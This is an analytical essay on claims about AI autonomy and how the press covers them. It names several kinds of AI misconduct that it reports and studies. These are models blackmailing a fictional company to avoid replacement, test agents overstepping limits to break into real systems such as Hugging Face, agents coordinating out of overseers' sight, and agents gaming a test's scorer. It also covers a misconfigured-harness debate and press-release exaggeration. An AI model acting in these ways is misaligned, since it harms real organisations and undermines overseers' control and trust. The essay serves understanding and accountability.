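The reports attracted wide attention, and in June Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. Anthropic wrote in a summary, reprinted in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, that it wanted to find risky behaviour before it causes real harm. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), each model controlled an e-mail account at a fictional company, had a harmless business goal and could read the company's internal messages. The researchers threatened the model with replacement, changed the company's direction to conflict with the model's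 goal, or did both. Models from every developer acted against the company in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal.

When the test combined a threat of replacement with a conflict over goals, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a control with the same compromising e-mails but neither pressure, none of the models tested resorted to blackmail. When the researchers kept both pressures and added explicit instructions against such conduct, Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 96% to 37%.

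VentureBeat put "up to 96%" in its headline without mentioning that the company was invented. Its article gave a range of 65% to 96% for leading models and stated that they "didn't just malfunction when pushed into corners", but the researchers had deliberately designed the test to corner them. Fortune (2025) was more careful, reporting that the models would normally refuse harmful requests and that Anthropic had limited their choices. Readers could work out most of what the researchers had done from Fortune's article, but not from the number alone.

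### Does a staged result show anything?

Critics can reasonably object that a test with two options, one of them blackmail, reveals only what the researchers put into it. An office worker's inbox rarely contains evidence of an affair and a shutdown notice in the same week, and a program trained on novels and film scripts may continue the plot that such e-mails suggest. The researchers may also have tried several plots before settling on this one. In that case, the 96% blackmail rate is high partly because they chose a plot that often led to blackmail.

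The control answers part of the objection. The models had the same compromising e-mails in both versions but resorted to blackmail only when the researchers added a threat or a conflict of goals, so the e-mails alone did not cause it. The models also had an option other than blackmail, and took it in some runs. In the engineering sense of autonomy, the model made the choice, even though people had written both options.

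The suspicion that the model was following a plot is harder to dismiss, because researchers can't easily tell whether it was "playing a role" or pursuing a goal. The difference matters less for safety than for prediction. An agent with access to a real mailbox would send the threatening message in either case, and the recipient would be just as threatened. But if the behaviour depends on e-mails that look like a thriller, ordinary office mail may hardly ever trigger it.

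Models can also behave differently in a test than in real work. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test. The artificial scene may therefore have made blackmail less common in some runs, but the figures show only a correlation, and what a model writes about its situation doesn't necessarily explain what it does next.

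Defenders of such tests add that the researchers disclosed the set-up and journalists left it out. This is largely true of Anthropic's study, since the company stated that the scenarios were artificial and that it knew of no such blackmail in real use. It is less true of the CAPTCHA test, because OpenAI's short description omitted the hints and readers had to find them in a separate six-page record. It is not true of the drone story, because the speaker made the first error.

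A staged result can therefore show that a model can do something, and that a particular change in its circumstances makes the behaviour more common. Staged tests can also be used to compare models, if they all face the same scene. They can't give a rate for ordinary use, and a result near zero doesn't prove that a model is safe, since a different scene might have produced a different result. Developers also can't assume that a test's effects will stay inside the test, because in 2026 several models broke into real outside systems during security tests.

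### Moltbook: agents and their owners

The two most widely reported scenes of early 2026 were public websites, and nobody published an account of who had set up what. Moltbook, which opened on 27 January, was a Reddit-like discussion site meant for AI agents. Within days, agents there seemed to be discussing their own consciousness and founding a religion. Some researchers accepted that only agents were taking part. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a site whose participants are all language-model agents, with no human users "in the interaction loop".

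Researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 each. A simple program could register millions of agents, and a person could post under an agent's name. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

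The ratio of 88 accounts to each owner suggests that software produced much of whatever the accounts posted, since an owner is unlikely to type for all 88, yet it is often read as proof that people wrote the posts. The ratio doesn't show that the accounts posted at all, or that the software was an AI, since a ten-line script can post a fixed sentence every hour. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers the first 61 days, found 175,036 accounts that had written a post or comment, although Moltbook claimed over two million registered agents. Its researchers could retrieve only some of the comments, so they will have missed some accounts. They also could not tell which accounts were autonomous, which were following a person's directions and which a person was operating directly.

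*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Many of the agents ran on software that wakes them at regular intervals, so an agent left alone tends to post on a regular schedule. An account that posts three times in ten minutes and then nothing until the next evening probably had a person prompting it. The study traced the posts about AI consciousness to accounts with clear signs of human involvement. This doesn't show that people wrote the posts, because an owner who interrupts the schedule might have dictated the post, suggested the topic or only told the agent to post sooner.

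Owners also influence agents that they leave to run unattended. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that an owner writes text files setting out an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting, and that the agent reads them as it runs. These files may specify every opinion or contain only two vague lines. If an agent's file says that it is fascinated by machine consciousness, that is enough to explain a post from it on the subject.

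The agents still did a great deal without supervision. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that 93.8% of the autonomous comments were direct replies to a post rather than part of a longer conversation. When one agent commented on another's post, the other almost never reciprocated, and such exchanges were 23 times rarer than on human social networks. Posts that followed the site's suggested topics got 4.9 times as much engagement as other posts. A fair headline would have been "AI agents post millions of comments and mostly ignore each other", which is much less alarming than the headlines about consciousness.

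### RentAHuman: who was hiring?

RentAHuman, which opened in the first week of February 2026, offered to let AI agents search for, book and pay people for jobs in the physical world. Two days after the launch, it claimed to have more than 73,000 people for hire, but Futurism's *Meat Space* reported only 83 visible profiles, including founder Alexander Liteplo's.

*The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by Artificial Studio, a company that sells AI tools, retells an investigation by Eva Wolfangel of the German newspaper Die Zeit. The researcher Christopher Helm had downloaded RentAHuman's unprotected data, which contained about 500,000 profiles. More than 400,000 were duplicates, and every profile had a zero under "Total Bookings". Three people had said publicly that an agent called Memeothy, already known for the religion on Moltbook, had hired them. All three told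 Wolfangel that they had contacted the bot themselves, and the arrangements had gone through private messages on X. When Die Zeit wrote to Memeothy through RentAHuman, the replies took more than a week, which suggested that a person was involved.

The blog also alleges that the founders' real aim was to sell the website's domain name at a profit. Its evidence is a post in which Liteplo wrote that this could become "the most profitable domain trade of the decade". That post alone doesn't establish their motive, and the founders did not answer Die Zeit's questions.

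A separate study, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), looked at the jobs instead of the profiles. It covered all 303 jobs that were publicly visible on 20 February. The site's labels show that 204 were posted through the web page meant for people and 99 through the connections meant for software. Neither number is a count of AI employers, because a person can post through a software connection and a program can operate a web page. The site's field for customer type does not identify them either, because it read "human" for 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 posted through software connections.

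Mehta and Deshkumar found two accounts that looked like agents acting for themselves, one of them a coding assistant's account handing out parts of its work. They could not rule out a person behind either. Workers sent almost 51,000 applications, but 35 of the 37 jobs listed as completed showed no places filled. One of the researchers applied for a job, followed an Instagram page as asked and sent a screenshot. The customer never accepted the application or paid.

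The blog's statement that no job was ever completed may still go too far. Mehta and Deshkumar's data include 39 jobs with the status "assigned" and nine that were partly filled. RentAHuman let customers either book a person directly or advertise a job, and "Total Bookings" may have counted only direct bookings. Software was also active on the site. In *Boss Moves*, Wilkins summarises how Rogers, a WIRED reporter, tried to earn money there. An AI employer sent Rogers incessant messages, then began writing to Rogers's work e-mail address. Rogers's last job, putting up Valentine's Day flyers, turned out to be another advertising campaign for AI. The bot was more autonomous than Die Zeit's findings suggest, though its messages served a campaign that somebody had presumably designed.

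The original story persisted after the investigation. In July, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) still described a site where agents post tasks, pick workers and pay them, and argued that labour law was not ready. The legal question is real because the site does let agents do all of this, but the February figures suggest that they had not often done so.

Those figures are now ten months old, and the business has grown. The company's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists work it has handled, such as recording household chores to train robots and taking photographs in shops. In early December 2026 RentAHuman claimed to have more than 787,000 profiles. It still advertised on its home page that AI agents could now hire people, but the offers underneath were for human customers, who could set a budget and send somebody to inspect a shopfront or collect a package.

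## The 2026 test break-ins: "rogue AI" or human error

Anthropic invented the company in its blackmail tests, so no real person received a threat. But in 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) entered, or tried to enter, the computer systems of real organisations. One account of these incidents is that AI "went rogue", and another is that somebody misconfigured a test and the software followed its instructions.

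The agents were taking hacking tests, which developers use to find out what a model could do and what safeguards it needs. Testers typically hide secret text on a practice machine and tell the model to break in and fetch it.

In the largest incident, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the attack for METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

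Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. Each involved a copy of Claude working alone. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs at AISI. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

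### The "rogue" story and its critics

Many headlines portrayed the AI systems as having a will of their own. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) included the line "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own", and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* covered the AISI tests. The subheading of Dunton's (2026) *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* attributed "went rogue" to AISI, but AISI's word was "unsanctioned", which means only that nobody had approved the actions.

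In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), Anika Collier Navaroli objected to language that gives machines human traits such as wanting or deciding. She argued that AI companies use it to avoid accountability for flaws that people designed into their systems, and that journalists who borrow it add to the problem, a concern the Associated Press had raised the month before. Her example was a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi because the password was only a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment. The comparison explains the role of weak security well, but it explains less well why hundreds of agents carried on after writing that the target was off limits.

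Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), an essay for the magazine Noema, that the fear of rogue AI contradicts itself. People who hold this fear imagine a machine intelligent enough to overpower everybody, yet unable to see that it is carrying out an instruction to an absurd extreme. In their view, general intelligence includes the ability to step back and question a plan when events show that it makes no sense. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever story the preceding text has set up. On this view, the break-ins show the limits of the models' intelligence, and the danger comes from giving such systems work that requires judgement.

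The transcripts support part of this. Many agents did continue a plot long after a sensible person would have asked for help. But the argument depends on agents stopping when they recognise that a plan is wrong, and many didn't. One agent at OpenAI wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It saw the problem and went ahead anyway, as people sometimes do. Other agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't." Archer and Suhendra could reply that refusing is also a way of continuing a story. But then no behaviour could count against their view, and it would be a claim about what understanding is rather than about what the agents will do.

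Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, including late disclosure. In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had earlier taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and that OpenAI had apparently known for months. Moody didn't dismiss the danger, and the article covers the investigators' findings at length and reports researchers' calls to slow AI development.

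### What people had decided

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist who writes about AI, listed the human decisions behind the Hugging Face attack in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an article for Cybernetic Forests. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards, set tasks that may have had no answer, left a way out of the test environment and failed to watch the agents. He described the agents as "off leash". The other two organisations had made some of the same choices.

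| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking | Off on purpose | Off on purpose | Off on purpose |
| Internet access | Blocked, but the agents found a way round | On by mistake, though the prompt told Claude it was off | On by choice |
| The task | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look | In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed |
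| Monitoring | The company's monitors did not cover this test | Nobody checked the logs as the tests ran | No live monitoring designed for the test |
| When staff noticed | Message-board activity in late May, the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | July and August, for incidents going back to January | 28 July, within days |

Turning off the filters is easier to defend than the rest of what the organisations did. All three explained that a test would underestimate what a model can do if filters stopped it partway through. But testing a model's full abilities without filters also calls for stronger isolation and closer monitoring, which none of them had.

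OpenAI also chose to launch tens of thousands of agents at once, which made rare behaviour likely to appear somewhere. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would leave a note for others. Among 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one does so is 86%, and every agent that finds the note can answer it. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI had started, which most headlines about a "swarm" left out.

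OpenAI also had warnings. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The people who handled it did not know what the messages meant, and hacking tests resumed within days. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI's security staff noticed nothing until 19 July. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted them more than a day before the break-in. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, alleges that the attack was foreseeable.

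Details came slowly even after the public announcement on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more details and that the company had not said when it would release them. The full report appeared on 26 August.

Some critics think the "rogue" story benefits OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called it "a convenient framing" that lets the company escape responsibility while making its models look powerful. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought the July announcement was public relations first and an apology second. It described a "highly isolated environment" and did not mention the warnings in May. But the August report was much franker about the company's own failures, and it is the source for most of what critics now say about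 them.

In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton rejected the stronger claim that the attack was a marketing stunt. OpenAI had lost control of its models, the models had attacked one of its partners, and the company had taken days to notice. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, doubted that any publicity could be worth that.

### The "misconfiguration" story and the replies to it

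The human-error account also began with a company. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model that runs its commands, and alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic had told Claude to break into a target and that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. Practice targets often look realistic, so Claude had some reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise.

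In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. By then its researchers had done more than read the transcripts.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year 2026. The researchers gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the task history. These copies were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system, so the model could evidently interpret the signs correctly when it wasn't carrying out an attack.

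The researchers also restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the run, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm to real people more often but attacked about as often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In August, AISI was unsure whether the agents in its own tests knew that their targets were real. Anthropic's experiment suggests that evidence of this may make little difference to how Mythos 5 acts unless it is unambiguous.

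Two other Claude models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A third, unreleased model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real. In July Anthropic treated this as a reason for cautious optimism, but it had seen the behaviour in only one run, and in the restarted runs the model usually carried on.

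Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents. It described the problem as biased reasoning and recklessness. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. This incident looks more like the result of a badly designed test than the other three do.

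The main finding at OpenAI was that the agents coordinated. Each agent was instructed to solve its task by one specified method, and nobody told the agents to contact one another, but Wijk and colleagues found that they formed teams, assigned work and shared results. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Some agents took risks that could only help others, such as trying a trick that would probably ruin their own chance of finishing. Faulty containment can explain how the agents got out, but not why they worked together or chose that target.

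The claim that "nobody told them to" is accurate for the test but less accurate for the training. OpenAI trains some of its agents to work in teams and believes the unauthorised messages began as a side effect of this. It also found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them during one training run, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. People designed the rewards but did not intend them to encourage probing.

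The misconfiguration story doesn't explain how the agents in AISI's tests got internet access. AISI gave it to them deliberately, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) pointed out, so they did not break out of anything. AISI did find faulty prompts, and suspected that seemingly impossible tasks push models towards riskier methods. But in some runs an agent behaved the same way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

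### What the investigators were able to examine

OpenAI invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt in and gave them more than a thousand transcripts and free use of its models, but did not pay them. It also set the limits of their work. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They could not question the unreleased model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack.

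They mostly asked what the agents did and why. The agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The most detailed independent account therefore covers what the agents did, while the evidence about what people did comes largely from OpenAI. A reader who relied on the independent report alone could easily conclude that the agents mattered more than the company's decisions.

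The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught these assistants making errors, and warned that the summaries might be too charitable about the attacking agents' deceptions or might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated those agents had been. Such exaggeration would bear directly on the "rogue" story, but it probably doesn't affect the main findings much, because the original messages survive and the investigators had well over 95% of those on the main board. What a particular agent was trying to achieve is less certain.

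Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that the investigators did not think the assistants had deceived them, but could not confirm this. In September, Anthropic agreed to an eight-week METR investigation of Anthropic's own incidents, which the two can extend. The agreement gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

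The agents' motive was disputed. OpenAI (2026) first announced that they had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already work out the answers. Most wanted to learn how the test was scored, because they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks. In its August report, OpenAI accepts this for many of the agents but still lists looking up solutions as a main cause. The two accounts now differ mostly in emphasis.

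Views also differ on whether better engineering would have been enough. Khlaaf said that basic practices could have "perfectly prevented" the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic accepts that its own incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. Cotra, however, calls relying on isolation alone a "losing battle", since in six months agents with the same motives will be better at finding holes. These positions are compatible, because Khlaaf was talking about an attack that has already happened and Cotra about attacks by more capable agents.

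Other arguments are about wording. Rao, a writer who compared the rival interpretations, placed "autonomous machine civilization" at one extreme and an ordinary security failure at the other. Salvaggio objected that "1,200 agents" sounds like 1,200 independent minds, when nearly all of them were copies of one model. Wijk and colleagues give the same proportions, so nobody disputes that. Copies are likely to make the same mistake together, which is a good reason to avoid the word "civilization" but not to worry less, because a mistake made by 700 copies at once does more damage than a mistake made by one.

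"Rogue" has at least two meanings. It can mean acting outside permitted limits, which fits the Hugging Face agents, whose instructions restricted them to one method. It fits the Claude incidents less well, because Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to look. "Rogue" can also mean that an AI pursues its own aims against its makers, which is probably how readers of science fiction will understand it. The evidence for that is weak. The closest case is a group of OpenAI agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the "swarm", but even they were mostly helping other agents cheat on the same test.

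"Decide" causes similar trouble. Khlaaf said that the models have no autonomy or intent. In the engineering sense they had a great deal of autonomy, because the Claude runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours and no person chose the steps. Whether a program can intend anything depends on what "intend" means, so more transcripts won't settle it. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, worries that words such as "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience and distract from OpenAI's failures. Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, asked whether to stop talking about "faulty" models as if they were people. "Faulty" usefully points to a manufacturer, but it suggests that the model broke down, when OpenAI's agents were pursuing a high score, which their training had rewarded.

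### Changing the model and changing the setup

Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and ran different models in it, which helps separate the part the software played from the part the people played. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in roughly 30%. The scenario was the same each time, so the difference came from the models. The newer models took the harmful action only after writing that the scenario was simulated, which was true, so their rate in a real incident could be different.

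OpenAI measured how often its agents tried to break into surrounding systems during the hacking test. It found that adding the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had chosen to run the July test without them.

A better-behaved model would probably have done less damage in Anthropic's badly isolated test, and OpenAI's agents would probably have done far less with the usual protections in place. The people who set up the tests are responsible for the conditions and for releasing the agents into them. The agents also did things nobody had asked for, some of which their instructions ruled out. Salvaggio, who rejects the word "rogue", accepts that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and Newton, who thinks the critics are in denial, accepts that AI companies are responsible for what their models do.

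## How a claim travels from press release to headline

Most people learn what an AI system can do from a story that has already passed through several people. A company with a reason to announce something writes a press release or films a demonstration. A reporter turns that into an article, a sub-editor often writes the headline, and other outlets rewrite the article for their own readers. Sometimes a correction follows. Details of what people did, or of what the system did, can be lost at any of these stages.

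The Hugging Face attack went through nearly all of these steps, as Higgins describes in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026). A few weeks after OpenAI announced the attack, Michael Dalton, one of its engineering leads, told a security conference that "fully automated offensive attacks are real now". He also said that the agents could do only what their access and connections allowed. None of the alarmed reactions Higgins quotes includes this qualification. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network saw "a whole emergent AI society" in the agents' messages. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, wrote that the agents had "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack". Lieu's account has some basis, because investigators did find agents taking risks that could help only other agents, but it leaves out everything OpenAI's staff had decided beforehand.

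*The Hermon Moment* (2026), a paper on how the record of the attack became news, notes that the investigators' AI assistants had selected the material for their report. The Decoder's headline was "OpenAI's rogue AI collective", and its article described agents recruiting others and making sacrifices for a cause. *The Hermon Moment* does not treat such accounts as misinformation, arguing that reporters did not invent the message board and that people might not be able to understand the event without some kind of story.

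### What researchers measured in health news

To find out where a story went wrong, researchers need a fixed record to compare it with. Health news often has one, because it reports on published papers. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 related news stories.

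Coders looked for three kinds of exaggeration relative to the paper. The first was more direct advice to readers. The second was a stronger claim about cause, such as "drinking wine increases cancer risk" when the researchers had found only a correlation. The third was a conclusion about people from a study of animals, cells or computer simulations.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it when the release had it | News stories with it when the release did not |
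|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from other studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues express the gap as an odds ratio. For causal claims, 81% is odds of 81 to 19, or about 4.3, and 18% is odds of 18 to 82, or about 0.22, so the ratio is about 20. The ratio is 6.5 for advice and 56 for conclusions about people, though the last figure comes from only 115 stories and could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 211.

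Journalists added some exaggeration of their own. Multiplying the rates for causal claims by the number of stories gives roughly 75 exaggerated stories that followed an exaggerated release and 30 that followed a careful one. The study did not cover scientific journals' own releases, which some of those 30 stories may have copied. Press officers usually draft releases with the scientists, who approve them, so Sumner and colleagues held the scientists responsible for most of the exaggeration.

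Exaggerating brought little or no extra coverage. Newspapers covered 57% of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was also about seven percentage points for exaggerated advice and for exaggerated conclusions about people, so a small benefit remains possible.

The study shows only an association between exaggeration in press releases and in news stories. Some findings are easy to overstate, so a press officer and a reporter who read the same paper could each exaggerate it independently. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison on releases from 2014 and 2015. But testing whether exaggeration in releases causes exaggeration in the news required changing the releases.

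Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested changes to press releases with nine British press offices, which sent them 312 drafts. The researchers randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups. For one group they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, for another a sentence on whether the study could establish a cause, and for a third both. The control group got a trivial suggestion, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any change. Coders who did not know which group each release was in then examined 2,257 news stories.

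Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested better wording and in 52% when they hadn't. The effect on the articles' main claims was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment was unlikely to find a larger effect because the press offices had become more careful on their own. Among releases about observational studies, 70% of headlines were suitably cautious without a suggestion and 76% with one.

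Adams and colleagues therefore also compared releases by their final wording. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% when it didn't. About 20% of stories mentioned whether the study could show a cause if the release had done so, compared with under 1% otherwise. These differences are large, but they are associations, because the press offices chose the wording. The randomised result supports a small effect on headlines. Careful claims did not reduce coverage in either comparison, and coverage was 55% in each randomised group.

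The problem is probably worse in AI than in health research. AI companies often sell the model they announce, whereas universities don't usually sell the drugs described in their press releases. There is also often no independent paper to check the announcement against, as was the case with Amazon's shops.

### Who speaks in AI coverage

In 2018 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford published an analysis of eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. According to its announcement, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' new products, announcements and initiatives, and a third were "based on industry sources". In a follow-up, the same researchers give 33% as industry's share of the sources. These are different measures, since one article can have several sources,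 so the announcement seems to have slightly misstated the study's finding.

That follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), counted how often 114 British and American outlets had mentioned the 300 most cited academic AI researchers in the two countries. The 16% with ties to industry got 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. Publicity departments may explain part of the gap, but companies also hire academics who are already famous.

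Some journalists told Brennen and colleagues that they had to meet traffic targets on tight deadlines, so they returned to reliable topics and to people who gave good quotes. Some said they regularly wrote from press releases, while others strongly denied doing so. Some reused quotes from other outlets, which one tabloid reporter described as "bridging the line with stealing". A researcher who appears in one article is therefore likely to appear in several, and readers may mistake five versions of one interview for five independent reports.

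In a more recent count, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people The New York Times quoted on AI from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. The newspaper tended to call them experts and to present academics and campaigners as sceptics. The 67% can't be compared directly with the 33% from Britain, because the British count covered different outlets and used a different method. Heavy use of industry sources doesn't prove that a story is wrong, since reporters could only have learned from Amazon's staff how many receipts people had checked. Problems start when reporters don't ask a company's staff which steps they did themselves.

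Reporters can also frame AI through a story's moral. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and had two language models write the moral of each. North American stories were more often about risk, greed or scepticism, and less often about progress or cooperation. But this caution largely reflected a negative tone in North American news generally. About 33% of the region's AI stories were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions, but so were 41% of its articles in a comparison set that mentioned AI without being about it. Adjusting for negative tone reduced North America's lead in cautionary morals from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

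These results fit well with a Canadian study, cited in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which concluded that "tech news tends to be techno-optimistic". Two thirds of the North American AI stories were neutral or positive. You can't tell from a story's tone whether it gave the machine too much credit, because a frightening article about rogue agents and a cheerful one about a robot artist can both leave out the engineers.

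### Human verbs and missing people

Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, had people mark anthropomorphic wording (wording that treats a machine as a person) in 49 news articles from 2023 and about 600 research paper abstracts from a 2022 conference on language technology. Such wording appeared in 88% of the articles. The paper's summary gives 74% for the abstracts, but its own counts, 386 out of 603, come to 64%.

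News articles were more likely than abstracts to include at least one verb normally used for people, mostly because they were longer, averaging about 15 claims to an abstract's six. The share of claims with such a verb was nearly the same, at 24% in the news and 23% in the abstracts. Most of these verbs were words such as "learnt" and "predicted", which specialists read as technical terms. More explicit verbs, such as "understands" or "knows", appeared in 7.3% of claims in the news and 2.9% in the abstracts.

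Shardlow and colleagues also trained a program to score abstracts, and found that abstracts have come to describe AI in more human terms at every conference and journal they examined. That trend is less certain, because the best program they tested explained less than a quarter of the variation in the human markers' scores. News From The States reported that Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University were surprised to find that news writers did not typically describe AI in human terms, and that a verb like "learns" did not always imply that the technology was a person. The studies may not conflict, because three quarters of the claims that Shardlow's team marked did not describe AI in human terms either.

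A news story can avoid using human verbs for an AI system and still leave out what people did. Shardlow and colleagues give the example of a news sentence in which a system "lied" about having a visual impairment, which matches the story of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA. If an editor replaced "lied" with "gave a false answer", the sentence would still leave out the money, the login and the hints that the testers provided.

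### Pitfalls that concern autonomy

*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), analyses more than 50 articles from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. Four of the pitfalls directly concern who did the work.

- Attributing agency to AI means describing a system as acting without human supervision, or implying that it soon will.
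- Downplaying human labour means leaving out the people who build a system or keep it running.
- Reusing publicity terms means repeating a company's words instead of explaining how the product works.
- Treating company spokespeople as neutral means relying on the people with most to gain from the claim.

In December 2019, a New York Times article about Bakpax, a program for marking homework, said that the program's marker "teaches itself how to score". Kapoor and Narayanan explain that it compared pupils' answers with correct answers that people had entered. Teachers had also written the assignments and digitised them. Kapoor and Narayanan's post *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* reports that the article took the term "auto-grade" from Bakpax's publicity and that nearly all its sources were company spokespeople. The program did award the marks, but "auto-grade" was misleading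 because it made that one step sound like the whole job.

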